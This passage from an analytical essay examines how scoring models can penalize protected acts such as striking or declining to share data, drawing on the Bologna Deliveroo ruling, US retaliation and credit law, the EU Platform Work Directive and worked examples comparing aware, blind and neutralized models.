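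It is also debatable whether the discrimination was only indirect, a question Marzia Barbera discusses in *Discriminazioni algoritmiche e forme di discriminazione* (2021). The judge found that Deliveroo deliberately withheld from strikers a correction it made for others, which sounds close to a decision about strikers. But Deliveroo also withheld it for nearly every other kind of absence.

The court awarded €50,000 to the unions, not to individual riders, for harm to the collective interest they represented. Deliveroo also had to publish the order on its website and pay for an extract in a national newspaper. The order did not require Deliveroo to modify its algorithm, because the company had stopped using the ranking on 2 November 2020, before the ruling. The employers' organization IOE incorrectly reports in *Italy* that the court told the company to modify it.

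IOE reports that Matteo Sarzana, Deliveroo's general manager in Italy, said the trial had not produced "a single case of objective and real discrimination". A spokesperson quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italian court rules against discriminatory rider ranking algorithm* said the judgment concerned an old, optional booking system. The fact that the system was optional had not helped Deliveroo in court, because the judge found that bookings could take up most of the available work.

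Sarzana had a point about the evidence. The unions did not identify a rider who had lost a place in the ranking by going on strike, and the rider who dropped down a group did not say that he had been striking. But under Italian law a potential disadvantage was enough, so the unions did not need to identify such a rider. The judge decided the case in a summary procedure without seeing the formula. A union official testified that riders avoided strikes for fear of losing future work, which supported the claim, but she was reporting what riders had told her.

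Without the formula, we cannot tell how large the penalty was. Deliveroo's groups were percentages of all riders, so a striker's place depended on what everyone else did. If every rider had missed the same number of sessions in a strike, their order might hardly have changed. A small strike would have lowered its participants' ranking more, because they would have fallen behind everyone who kept working. The worked example instead uses a fixed threshold of 90, so Ana loses her priority no matter how many others join her.

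### The lender that wanted no disputes

In the American case, *Kolodzinski v. Pentagon Federal Credit Union* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin, 2018), the credit union suspended John Kolodzinski's home equity application over five disputed debts. He had the disputes removed, as the lender required, but the lender then refused the loan because his credit score had fallen below its minimum.

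Judge J. P. Stadtmueller dismissed the suit mainly because he thought Kolodzinski had not exercised a right under the consumer-credit laws. The provisions Kolodzinski cited require debt collectors and other companies that report debts to disclose when a consumer disputes a debt. The judge read them as giving consumers a right to sue companies that failed to do this, and Kolodzinski had not sued anyone. In two earlier cases he cited, borrowers had gone ahead with claims that lenders penalized them for suing under those laws.

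The US District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin also relied on the fact that the lender's rule was uniform. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), allowed lenders to limit the credit history they would consider if they applied the limit to everyone without regard to a "prohibited basis". The regulation uses that term for grounds on which lenders may not discriminate, such as race, sex or the good-faith use of consumer-credit rights. Kolodzinski argued that a ban on disputes was a limit based on the use of those rights. The court answered that the lender demanded a dispute-free report from every applicant.

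This answer works only if disputing a debt is not a protected act. A ban on disputes burdens only people who have disputed something. If the delivery platform barred anyone who had ever gone on strike from booking first, it would plainly be penalizing strikes, even though the rule applied to all riders. Deliveroo's rule was more neutral than the lender's because it counted missed sessions of every kind. It was still unlawful because the Italian court accepted that strikes were protected and the law covered indirect discrimination.

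The judge also asked in a footnote which decision Kolodzinski was challenging. If it was the final refusal, the judge thought the claim failed at once, because the low score was an innocent reason to refuse. But Kolodzinski said the score fell because he had met the lender's condition. The footnote did not decide the case, because the judge assumed for the rest of the opinion that refusing to consider an application could count as retaliation.

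### The American credit rule of April 2026

When Stadtmueller ruled, Regulation B still recognized disparate impact claims, though his opinion does not discuss them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed them in a final rule published in April 2026. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) states that the Act does not provide for an "effects test", the regulation's name for disparate impact. The rule was due to take effect on 21 July 2026, 90 days after publication.

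The effects test had been part of the regulation since 1977. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the original version, relied on committee reports in which members of Congress endorsed the approach in *Griggs*. The CFPB now says the Fed should have started from the statute, which, unlike employment laws that forbid practices that "otherwise adversely affect" workers, has no wording about the consequences of a lender's actions. About 64,500 people and organizations commented on the proposal, and most opposed it. Many warned that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. The CFPB replied that effects-based liability could burden AI developers and hold back models that might extend credit to more people.

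A consumer group opposed the change by citing a difference in ECOA's wording. The Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and similar characteristics, but uses "because" when it forbids discrimination against applicants who have used a consumer-credit right. The group took "on the basis of" to be broader and to include indirect discrimination. That argument would have done little for people who use their credit rights, since it makes the retaliation clause the narrower one. The CFPB thought the difference was only grammatical and that neither phrase covered indirect discrimination.

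Under the new rule, lenders remain liable for neutral-looking criteria that are proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" on protected grounds. The CFPB also kept its ban on using any prohibited basis except age as a variable in statistically derived credit-scoring systems, and age may not count against elderly applicants. Using consumer-credit rights in good faith is a prohibited basis, so a lender may not give a model a column that records it. On Stadtmueller's reading, a column for lawsuits under consumer-credit laws would be illegal, but a column for disputes might be allowed.

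Suppose a lender's model has no such column, but training gives a negative weight to frequent letters to the lender because borrowers who wrote frequently defaulted more. Many of those letters come from borrowers using their rights. If someone at the lender chose that input to target those borrowers, the lender is liable. If the weight came from training alone, it is hard to see whose intention a court could identify.

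It is harder to say whether the word "applied" covers a lender that learns from an audit what the input is doing and keeps using it. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about a hiring preference for veterans that mostly benefited men, the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose means acting "because of" a harm and not merely "in spite of" it. If courts read the credit rule the same way, the lender could defend itself by showing that it kept the input for its accuracy. The audit would still help a borrower if it showed that the lender ignored a harmless alternative, because that would make the lender's explanation less believable.

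The commentary refers to proxies for protected "characteristics", but using a right is an act, so a lender might argue that a proxy for that act falls outside the exception. This argument seems weak, because elsewhere the regulation uses "characteristics" for everything on the prohibited list.

Courts do not have to accept the CFPB's interpretation, because *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) requires judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers indirect discrimination. The Ninth Circuit held in 1982 that it does, and two other appeals courts have assumed so without deciding. Supporters and opponents of the rule both noted that lenders would still face effects-based claims under the Fair Housing Act and some state laws. Those claims are less help here, because the Fair Housing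 Act does not list the use of consumer-credit rights as a protected characteristic.

### A ban on predicting who will use a right

The European Union has gone further for platform workers. Article 7(1)(d) of its Platform Work Directive (2024) forbids digital labour platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to "process personal data to predict the exercise of fundamental rights", including freedom of association and the right to collective bargaining and action. The ban protects self-employed riders as well as employees and applies from the start of recruitment.

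The prediction itself is unlawful, so a rider does not have to show an adverse decision, a motive or a disadvantage to strikers. American labour law also forbids selecting likely strikers for layoff, but an employer violates it only by acting against them. The directive covers only platforms, so it would not apply to a supermarket chain that scored its own employees on how likely they were to unionize, though other laws might.

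The ban would not help Ana, because her platform's formula counts cancellations after they happen and does not predict strikes. Her remedy has to come from a rule like the one the Bologna court applied. A model that forecasts how many riders will fail to turn up on Friday is a harder case. If its data include past strikes, some of its forecasts for individual riders will partly predict who will strike. The words "to predict" suggest that the platform's purpose matters, and a platform could say that it wanted to predict staffing. A regulator could answer that the system processed personal data and predicted who would strike, whatever the platform called it. An auditor would be wise to check what the forecasts actually predict as well as what the platform calls them.

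Data-protection authorities enforce Article 7 and can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater, the higher limit in the EU's general data-protection law. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Until a state does so, its riders cannot sue a private platform on Article 7 alone, because an EU directive does not impose duties directly on private companies. They can ask a national court to interpret existing national law in line with the directive, as far as the wording of that law allows.

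### Whether a model can know about an act

American retaliation claims usually fail if the person who made the decision did not know about the protected act, because a manager cannot punish a complaint she has never heard of. The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to disability discrimination in *Raytheon Co. v. Hernandez* (2003). Joel Hernandez had resigned after testing positive for cocaine, and the company later refused to rehire him under a policy against taking back anyone who had left for misconduct. The employee who rejected his application said she did not know about his history of addiction. The Court reasoned that if this was true, the addiction could not have been even part of her reason. It treated the uniform policy as a legitimate explanation and said any complaint about the policy's effects belonged in a disparate-impact claim, which Hernandez had raised too late.

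Deliveroo's statement that it did not know why riders were absent would have been a strong defence in that case, but the Bologna court based its finding of liability on it. Under an intent-based law, ignorance tends to show that the protected act was not the reason for the decision, while under a law on indirect discrimination it can show that the organization made no allowance for people it had to protect.

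A model complicates the American approach because information about an act can affect a score without anyone noticing. The delivery platform's managers know that there was a strike and may know that Ana joined it, but the formula receives only her three late cancellations. If no manager looks at individual scores, nobody who knows she joined the strike takes part in refusing her, yet the strike still lowers her score by ten points. Lack of knowledge is therefore much weaker evidence that an act did not influence a formula than it is for a human decision, where it is good evidence.

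It seems more sensible to ask what people in the organization knew about a strike, and when, than whether the model's inputs reveal who took part. Inputs reveal so many things that the second test would make the knowledge requirement almost meaningless, and it would do little to establish intent. The engineer who picked the inputs may have known that one of them tracked strikers, or a manager may have seen the strikers' scores fall together and left the formula alone. Such evidence could support an intentional claim, though after *Feeney* knowing about the harm would not always be enough. A test based on what people knew also gives organizations a reason not to check whether their models harm strikers.

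A model can also make the opposite mistake and flag someone who has not exercised a protected right. In *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), a police department demoted a detective because his superiors thought he was supporting a candidate for mayor. He had only been collecting a campaign sign for his bedridden mother. The Supreme Court held that he could still sue under the First Amendment because the employer's reason for demoting him was what mattered. By the same logic, a public employee might have a claim if a manager punished them because software wrongly identified them as a political campaigner. If the software wrongly predicted some other protected act, the punished person's right to sue would depend on the law protecting that act.

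### Ratings from a supervisor who retaliates

When a model learns from retaliatory ratings, a court has to decide whether the raters' motive still counts. The closest precedent concerns a human resources executive who relied on other people's reports. Vincent Staub was a technician at an Illinois hospital and a member of the Army Reserve, which required him to train one weekend a month and for several weeks a year. His supervisor and her boss resented the absences. The supervisor gave him a written warning about leaving his work area, and her boss later reported that Staub had violated it. Staub said both accusations were unfounded. Linda Buck, who ran human resources and had no hostility toward the military, reviewed his file and fired him.

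A jury found for Staub, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because Buck had not relied on the hostile supervisors alone. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). It held that an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of hostility to military service and intends the act to cause an adverse decision, and the act is a proximate cause of the eventual decision. Proximate cause excludes links that are too "remote, purely contingent, or indirect". Lawyers call this cat's-paw liability, after a fable in which a monkey gets a cat to pull chestnuts out of a fire.

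The delivery platform's dispatchers, who gave riders poor ratings for complaining, closely resemble Staub's supervisors if those ratings feed directly into those same riders' scores. The dispatchers acted out of hostility, presumably wanted the riders to lose work, and got that result through the formula. The formula is even less independent than Buck was, because it applies each rating without checking it or hearing from the rider. *Staub* interpreted a law that uses the motivating-factor standard, but a rider suing for retaliation under Title VII would also have to show that the ratings changed the result.

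The outcome is much less clear when the platform trains a model on those ratings and the model marks down a rider who complains a year later. The dispatchers never met this rider and may not have known that anyone would train a model. They intended to harm particular people, and *Staub* does not settle whether that intent can carry over to a stranger. The platform would argue that its own decisions to collect the ratings, choose them as labels and deploy the model make the link too remote. The rider would answer that the platform built the model to imitate the dispatchers' judgments, so the harm was a predictable result of those judgments. The rider has the better argument on causation, but the requirement of intent is a serious obstacle.

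The hospital had also argued that Buck's review broke the connection. The Court refused to treat every independent review as a defence. An employer can escape liability if the review finds reasons unrelated to the biased report. If the review takes the report into account without establishing that the decision was "entirely justified" apart from it, the report may remain a cause. A platform could run a similar check by retraining the model without the suspect ratings and seeing whether the rider still gets a low score. A manager who glances at the score and approves it has not tested whether the suspect ratings caused it.

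*Staub* dealt with supervisors and left open what happens when a coworker has the motive. In *Vasquez v. Empress Ambulance Service* (2016), a worker had complained of sexual harassment by a colleague, who then gave the company doctored messages to make her look like the harasser. The company fired her and, according to her complaint, refused to look at the evidence she offered from her own phone. The Second Circuit allowed her claim to proceed because an employer can be liable if its own negligence lets a coworker's retaliation succeed. This negligence test may suit training data better than a search for intent, because it depends on what the company did with the ratings. A platform that had received complaints about its dispatchers and trained on their ratings without checking them would have difficulty arguing that the result was an accident.

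## What it means for a model to give an act no weight

A platform accused of penalizing strikers might answer that its model gives strikes no weight. That could mean only that the model has no input recording who went on strike. It could also mean that the model doesn't use a proxy for striking, such as a rider's location on the day of the strike. Or it could mean that striking does not change the decision along any forbidden path. A forbidden path is a route by which the law does not allow a protected act to affect a decision.

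A model can lack a strike column and still use a proxy or cost strikers points.

### A penalty without a strike column

Suppose dispatchers took ten points off the rating of every rider who went on strike, and the platform trains a model on those ratings. The model's inputs don't record who went on strike, but they include a location flag that is set for nine in ten strikers and one in ten of the riders who worked. Half the riders went on strike, so nine in ten flagged riders are strikers, and flagged riders' ratings are nine points too low on average. Unflagged riders' ratings are one point too low on average. To match the ratings as closely as possible, the model scores every flagged rider, including the few who worked, eight points lower than it would without the flag. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, call deleting the protected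 attribute ineffective because other inputs still encode it.

A trace can also cause a penalty, as Ana's strike cancellations did, when nothing in the model serves to identify strikers.

Under British law too, leaving a protected characteristic out of a model's inputs does not rule out liability. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2025) says an organization can still be liable for direct discrimination if it uses an input that corresponds exactly to the characteristic, as pregnancy does to being female. It also notes that the law has no general ban on considering a protected characteristic. The paper discusses characteristics such as sex and race, so it is less certain how far these points apply to protected acts.

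A model can also have a strike column and not penalize strikers at all, as a small calculation shows.

### Three models trained on fair ratings

Suppose the platform stops setting the weight on cancellations by hand and lets a training program choose it. Let O be a rider's number of ordinary late cancellations. Riders average one each, with a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). Let A be 1 for riders who went on strike and 0 for the rest. Half of them did, and they were neither more nor less reliable than the others, so A is independent of O. The strike adds two late cancellations, as before, and the platform records only the total:

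C = O + 2A

We assume, in line with the Bologna ruling, that strike cancellations should not count against anyone. The training labels are a supervisor's ratings. A fair supervisor ignores the strike and rates each rider 80 − 4O. These ratings have their own scale, so the earlier threshold of 90 does not apply.

The program fits the model by least squares, choosing the weights that minimize the average squared gap between score and label. With a single input, the best weight is the covariance of the input and the label (a measure of how much they move together) divided by the variance of the input. The variance of A is ½ × ½ = ¼, so the variance of C is 1 + 4 × ¼ = 2.

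An aware model uses both C and A as inputs. Since O equals C − 2A, the program can reproduce every rating exactly:

80 − 4(C − 2A) = 80 − 4C + 8A

The strike adds two to C, which lowers the score by eight points, and the weight on A raises it by eight, so the net penalty for striking is zero.

A blind model uses only C. The covariance of C with the ratings is −4, because only the O in C is related to them. Dividing by the variance of C, which is 2, gives a weight of −2. The average rating is 76 and the average C is 2, so the fitted score is 80 − 2C, and two cancellations from the strike lower a rider's score by four points. Ana, with one ordinary cancellation and two from the strike, scores 74, two points below the supervisor's rating of 76. A rider who worked through the strike and cancelled late three times for ordinary reasons also scores 74, six points above the supervisor's rating of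 68.

A neutralized model is the aware model with each rider's A replaced by the average for all riders, which is ½. The score becomes 80 − 4C + 4, or 84 − 4C. The strike lowers a rider's score by eight points, twice as much as in the blind model.

With fair ratings, only the model that has the strike as an input, of these models, does not penalize it. The blind model cannot separate Ana's strike cancellations from ordinary ones, so it applies an intermediate penalty that is too large for hers and too small for everyone else's.

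In *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022) prove a more general version of this result. They compare the average gap between two groups in a model's predictions with the gap in its training labels. Under common training objectives such as squared error, a model that is given the sensitive attribute can achieve the best fit without widening the gap. In one of their examples, a model predicts who will pass the final test of a music course from an earlier test that some talented women fail unfairly. Men and women pass the final test equally often, but a model that isn't given gender rates women's chances four percentage points lower than men's on average. Adding gender as an input closes the gap.

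The guarantee covers group averages, not individuals. In the music example, adding gender as an input slightly lowers the scores of women who passed the early test, from 0.905 to 0.903, and raises the scores of women who failed it from about 0.10 to 0.14. Ashurst and colleagues warn that turning predictions into yes-or-no decisions can bring a gap back. On the platform, the aware model fully corrects Ana's score only because the strike added exactly two cancellations to every striker's record. If the number varied, the model would correct for roughly the average, and riders who had booked more shifts during the strike would still lose points.

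### Omitted-variable bias

The blind model's weight is wrong because of omitted-variable bias, the error that arises when a model leaves out something related both to the label and to an input it keeps. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020), a law review article on risk scores in criminal justice, uses the standard formula to show how a race-blind score picks up the effect of race. For the platform, it reads:

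blind weight on C = aware weight on C + (aware weight on A × slope of A on C)

The slope of A on C is how much the share of strikers rises with each extra recorded cancellation in a straight-line fit. The covariance of A and C is ½ and the variance of C is 2, so the slope is ¼. The formula gives −4 + 8 × ¼ = −2, as before.

Here the bias helps strikers, because a high count is partly a sign of having gone on strike, and strikers have better ratings than other riders with the same count. In the examples that worry lawyers, the bias usually has the opposite effect. The law review article uses a made-up group of 100 defendants, half of them Black. A criminal record raises the chance of missing a court date by 54 percentage points, and being Black raises it by 33. Eight in ten of the Black defendants have a record, compared with three in ten of the white defendants. If the model leaves out race,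 the formula raises the weight on a criminal record from 54 points to about 71, because most of the defendants with records are Black. The larger weight counts against everyone with a record.

### When the ratings are biased

Now suppose the supervisor deducts ten points from anyone who went on strike, so that the labels are 80 − 4O − 10A. Substituting C − 2A for O again, the aware model becomes:

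80 − 4C + 8A − 10A = 80 − 4C − 2A

The strike costs eight points through C and two more through A, which adds up to the supervisor's ten.

For the blind model, the covariance of C with the labels is −4 − 10 × ½ = −9. Dividing by 2 gives a weight of −4.5, so the strike lowers the score by nine points. The omitted-variable formula gives the same weight, −4 − 2 × ¼ = −4.5. Replacing A with ½ in the aware model gives a neutralized score of 79 − 4C, which the strike lowers by eight points.

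| Model | Score with fair ratings | Strike penalty | Score with biased ratings | Strike penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware | 80 − 4C + 8A | 0 | 80 − 4C − 2A | 10 |
| Blind | 80 − 2C | 4 | 80 − 4.5C | 9 |
| Neutralized | 84 − 4C | 8 | 79 − 4C | 8 |

More generally, if the supervisor deducts k points for striking, the penalty is k in the aware model, 4 + k/2 in the blind model and 8 in the neutralized model. The aware model is best for strikers when k is below 8 and worst when k is above 8, so a platform that does not know how biased its ratings are cannot tell which model to choose. With a deduction of 10 points, all three models leave a penalty of at least 8 points.

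Ceccon and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments on seven datasets, on subjects such as income, credit and medical images. They changed some of the disadvantaged group's favourable training labels to unfavourable ones, varied how well the other inputs revealed group membership, and tested the models on unaltered labels. Biased labels combined with strong proxies could do far more harm than having few members of the group in the training data, a problem fairness researchers stress more often.

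### Averaging out the act

The neutralized model follows a method from *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011). Pope and Sydnor proposed it to remove proxy effects while keeping more accuracy than banning every contentious input would, and illustrated it with data from an American programme that profiles unemployed workers. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues arrived at essentially the same procedure for insurance and worked out its mathematics in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (2022).

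Write f(x, a) for the aware model's prediction for a person with permitted inputs x and protected attribute a. The blind and neutralized predictions are both averages of f over the possible values of a, but they use different proportions:

Blind: Σₐ f(x, a) × P(a | x)

Neutralized: Σₐ f(x, a) × P(a)

P(a | x) is the share of people with inputs x who have attribute a, and P(a) is the share of the whole population who have it. The blind prediction therefore contains an implicit guess about the protected attribute based on x, while the neutralized prediction uses the same proportions for everybody.

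Lindholm and colleagues illustrate this with invented health-insurance data. Women who smoke make 0.241 claims per unit of cover and men who smoke make 0.167. Since 85 per cent of the smokers are women, an insurer that doesn't know policyholders' sex would expect 0.229 claims from any smoker. Women are only 45 per cent of all policyholders, and weighting the two smokers' rates by that share lowers the estimate to 0.200. The estimate for non-smokers rises from 0.176 to 0.184. Smokers still pay more because of smoking, but no longer pay extra because they are probably women.

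The method also works well on biased ratings if the only problem is a proxy. Ashurst and colleagues describe reviewers who give degrees in mathematics and statistics 5 points each, but add a point for men and take one off for women. Men are 80 per cent of the mathematicians and 20 per cent of the statisticians, so a blind model scores the mathematics degree at 5.6 and the statistics degree at 4.4. An aware model would attribute the whole difference to gender. Averaging its scores over equal numbers of men and women would then give both degrees 5.

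But averaging does not remove the protected attribute's effect on the permitted inputs. In the example of the 100 defendants, *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* puts the gap in average predicted risk between Black and white defendants at 60 percentage points when the model uses race. Averaging race out still leaves a gap of 27 points, because more of the Black defendants have criminal records. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) shows that a price can be free of proxy discrimination and still fail all three of the most popular tests of fairness between groups.

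Averaging leaves strikers with the full eight-point penalty for their two extra cancellations. It removes the supervisor's bias, so the neutralized penalty stays at eight points however much the supervisor deducts. When the ratings are fair, though, averaging also removes the eight points that the aware model added back to strikers' scores, and instead adds four points to everyone's score. Lindholm and colleagues anticipated this kind of reversal. If most smokers in their data had been men, who make fewer claims, a blind price would have understated the cost of smoking, and averaging would have raised that estimate.

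Lindholm and colleagues justify the formula causally, as the result of setting x to a given value without letting the protected attribute influence it. This makes sense for smoking, which causes illness regardless of who smokes. But a fair supervisor's ratings depend only on ordinary cancellations, so the cancellation count does not have that kind of effect on them. They acknowledge that the causal interpretation fails when its assumptions do, although the price still meets their statistical definition. The neutralized score of 84 − 4C is therefore free of proxy discrimination by their definition, even though it takes eight points from every striker.

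*Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* uses a broader definition, which treats part of a model as a proxy if it correlates closely with the protected attribute and influences the result. C meets this definition because it has a correlation of about 0.71 with striking and determines the whole neutralized score. When a company says its model uses no proxies, an auditor needs to ask which definition the company means.

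An auditor who added the strike to the platform's model and looked only for inputs that lost their weight would wrongly pass the count of cancellations as legitimate. That check works in a toy example from *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025), where a bank predicts defaults from changes of surname and the number of joint accounts. Neither input predicts anything once a statistician adds marital status, which shows that both are proxies. But when the ratings are fair, adding the strike to the platform's model doubles the weight on each cancellation from 2 to 4.

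The method requires someone to decide which inputs are permitted. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* criticizes Pope and Sydnor for classifying inputs as socially acceptable, unacceptable or contentious, because people disagree about the classification and many inputs that look acceptable correlate with race. Late cancellations, for example, are an input that would look acceptable to almost any manager.

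The training data must also contain people with and without the protected attribute at each value of the permitted inputs, or the model has to extrapolate. If only strikers had six late cancellations, the platform would have no evidence of how a supervisor would rate a non-striker with six.

### Correcting the trace

A more direct remedy is to remove strike cancellations from the count before the model uses it, so that the input is O instead of C. With fair ratings, least squares then gives 80 − 4O, and the strike doesn't lower anyone's score. With the biased ratings it gives 75 − 4O, because the supervisor's deductions lower the average rating by five points and the model has no input that identifies strikers. Everyone's score therefore drops by five points, whether or not they went on strike.

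That result holds only if no other input reveals who went on strike. If the model also has the location flag, it will again take eight points off flagged riders. The platform can then both correct the count and average out the strike. An aware model with O, A and the flag as inputs assigns the full ten-point penalty to A and none to the flag, and averaging A out leaves 75 − 4O. In this example the two remedies together remove the whole penalty, because correcting the count removes the strike's trace and averaging stops the flag from acting as a proxy. If the supervisor had also been harsher about strikers' ordinary cancellations, the averaged model would take somewhat more points off everyone for each cancellation, but it still would not take extra points off for striking.

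Correcting the count is equivalent to using an aware model in which the ratio between the weights on A and C is fixed in advance. A score of 75 − 4(C − 2A) is the same as 75 − 4C + 8A. Training sets the weight on C, and because the rule is that a strike adds two cancellations, the weight on A must be −2 times that weight. A biased supervisor cannot change this ratio. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) describes a related procedure, which finds the relationship between the weights that would cancel a proxy's influence and then trains the model under that constraint.

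To give an act no weight, the platform has to correct every figure the act affected. A strike on a Saturday evening, for example, would also have lowered riders' participation figures in Deliveroo's ranking. For a rate, such as cancellations per booked shift, the platform should remove the strike shifts from both the cancellations and the booked shifts. If it removes them only from the cancellations, strikers will look more reliable than they are.

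### The objection to recording who went on strike

To correct Ana's count, the platform has to know which of her cancellations came from the strike. That requires a record of who went on strike, and a hostile manager could use the same record to punish them. European data-protection law treats trade-union membership as especially sensitive, and a strike record may reveal it. The record could also help an American worker prove that managers knew who went on strike, so a company's lawyers may advise against keeping one.

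The objection is weaker for family leave, which employers already record. For a strike on known dates, the platform can ignore everyone's cancellations on those days, so it doesn't need a list of who took part. It would lose a little information about ordinary reliability, but it would not need to ask why anyone was absent. This approach does not work for acts that people do separately and at different times, such as complaining about a supervisor.

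Alternatively, riders could report their own strike cancellations and ask the platform to remove them, which Deliveroo's riders could not do. But riders who fear retaliation may not report, and partial correction can make things worse for them. Suppose half the strikers report and the platform trains a blind model on the partly corrected count, using fair ratings. The variance of the count falls from 2 to 1.75, so the weight on each cancellation rises from 2 to about 2.3. Strikers who did not report then lose about 4.6 points instead of 4, while those who reported lose nothing.

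Averaging out needs less personal information because it uses the protected attribute only in training, not when scoring a rider. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) presents a neural network that can learn from data in which only some people's protected attributes are known. In tests on synthetic data, it clearly outperformed a conventional network trained only on the complete records. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) adapts the approach to privacy-protected attributes. Neither method would help Ana much, because averaging leaves in place the eight points she loses through the count.

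A union or another outside body could hold the list and send the platform only corrected counts. But the platform has its own record of cancellations, so it could find the strikers by subtracting one count from the other. To keep the list secret, either the outside body would also have to calculate the scores, or access to both counts within the platform would have to be strictly limited.

If strikes are not recorded, nobody can measure how much the model penalizes them. *Race-Aware Algorithms* similarly argues that discarding demographic information makes racial bias harder to detect and can sometimes make it worse. There are also legal obstacles. The American ban on using the exercise of consumer-credit rights as a variable in credit scoring appears to rule out an aware model, even if the variable would only cancel a penalty. It is less clear whether the ban would stop a lender from removing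 traces of people exercising those rights before the data reach the model.

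## Penalties for people who decline to share data

Declining to share data can also be a protected act. A rider might opt out of location sharing, ask the platform to delete old records or leave an optional question blank. A refusal usually appears in the data as a missing value, and a model can learn to penalize people for it.

Ana scored 95 before the strike. Suppose the platform adds location data as an optional input, and the riders who kept it switched off happened to have worse records in the training data. The model might then take ten points off when that data is missing. If Ana switched hers off, her score would drop to 85 and she would lose her early booking, as she did after the strike. The platform could undo the strike's effect by subtracting two cancellations, but it can't restore a location record it never had, so it has to decide how to score her without one.

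### Why silence looks like bad news

Economists have argued that when some people gain by disclosing information, everyone else may have to disclose it too. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each developed this "unraveling" argument in 1981 for sellers who know the quality of their goods. *Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet, 2011), a law review article, applies it to personal data.

The standard example is a crate that holds up to 100 oranges. The buyer can't open it before paying, and the seller may stay silent but faces a penalty for lying. A seller with 100 oranges will say so, because the buyer would take silence to mean fewer. The seller with 99 then has the fullest crate among those still silent, so she speaks up too. The same reasoning applies down to the seller with one orange.

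A platform could set off the same process by retraining its model, even if nobody there suspects riders who don't share of hiding anything. Suppose new riders can share a verified record of how often they were on time at another company, and their rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. The platform scores riders who share at their own rate, and everyone else at the average rate of those who did not share. At first nobody shares, so everyone scores 50, and riders with rates above 50 have a reason to share. Once they do, the remaining riders average 25, so the next model scores them at 25. Those above 25 then share, and the model after that scores the rest at 12.5.

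Peppet quotes an executive at a biometrics company that was installing iris scanners across the Mexican city of León: "Opting out actually puts more of a flag on you".

### Where the argument fails

The argument assumes that sharing data takes almost no effort and gives up almost no privacy. If the effort or lost privacy is as bad for each rider as losing ten points, riders who score below 20 stay silent. A rider who scores exactly 20 would net ten points by sharing, which is no better than being treated as average for the silent group. Peppet expects this obstacle to shrink as sensors and digital records make sharing easier.

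The platform must also be able to check what riders disclose. Otherwise, riders with poor records could claim perfect ones, and the platform would have no reason to trust a claim of a good record.

Another assumption is that silent people have the information and are choosing to hide it. A seller who doesn't know how many oranges are in the crate can't prove her ignorance, so the buyer can't tell what her silence means. Peppet thinks such uncertainty seldom protects personal data, because an insurer knows that drivers know how they drive. But people who refuse on principle also make silence harder to interpret. Suppose one rider in nine would never share, whatever their record. The process then stops at 25, the average for the silent group, which contains these riders, who average 50, and twice as many others, who average 12.5. The riders who refused on principle still score 25 points below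 their average record.

Declining to share data leads to a penalty only if the recipient infers something unfavorable from the refusal. Before a 1990 law required nutrition labels in the United States, makers of low-fat salad dressings used them and makers of fattier ones did not. According to a study Peppet cites, this was because shoppers could not tell how much fat an unlabelled dressing contained. He expects insurers to be less forgiving than shoppers. A trained model doesn't need to reason about why people withhold data, because it learns their average outcomes.

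Finally, people don't always do what would raise their score. In a study of about 3,000 applicants to colleges that made SAT scores optional, women and African Americans were more likely to withhold scores, even reasonably good ones. The researchers suggested that many in these groups regarded the test as unfair.

Unraveling is often incomplete, but people who stay silent can still be penalized. Peppet doubts that banning questions helps much, because people with favorable information volunteer it. A ban on volunteering it would raise free-speech objections. He prefers rules against using the information, such as the 2008 American law that stops health insurers from using genetic information.

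### Judging people only on what they shared

A narrower rule would let an organization use what people share but not the fact that others refused. *I Prefer Not To Say* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2022) formally defines this rule. In its example, a health insurer knows every customer's state and insurance plan and offers a fitness app that customers may decline.

The restriction on predictions for people who decline to share optional data has two parts. The predictions may depend only on the information everyone provides, and they may not be more accurate for non-sharers than those of the best model trained on that information alone across the whole population. A model that beat this benchmark must have learned something about non-sharers as a group.

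Within these limits, Leemann and colleagues show that the following model has the lowest possible error. For squared error, it predicts:

If a = 0: E[Y | b]

If a = 1: E[Y | b, a = 1, z]

E[Y | b] is the average outcome for everyone with the same basic information, whether or not they shared more. They call this property protected user consent. Their illustration includes three customers from New South Wales with the same basic plan:

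| Fitness score | Actual cost | Prediction from state and plan alone | Ordinary model with fitness scores | Protected consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | $3,000 | $24,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| 92% | $5,000 | $24,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Withheld | $64,000 | $24,000 | $64,000 | $24,000 |
| Total | $72,000 | $72,000 | $72,000 | $32,000 |

The ordinary model would predict $64,000 for any new customer with this plan who declined the app. Filling in the missing fitness score, which statisticians call imputation, does not solve the problem. If the insurer enters zero, or the average score of 89.5 per cent, no sharer in the table has that value, so a flexible model can still learn to predict $64,000 from it. Deleting the column that records who shared also fails, because the filled-in value still identifies who declined, much as other data can still identify strikers after a strike column is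 deleted.

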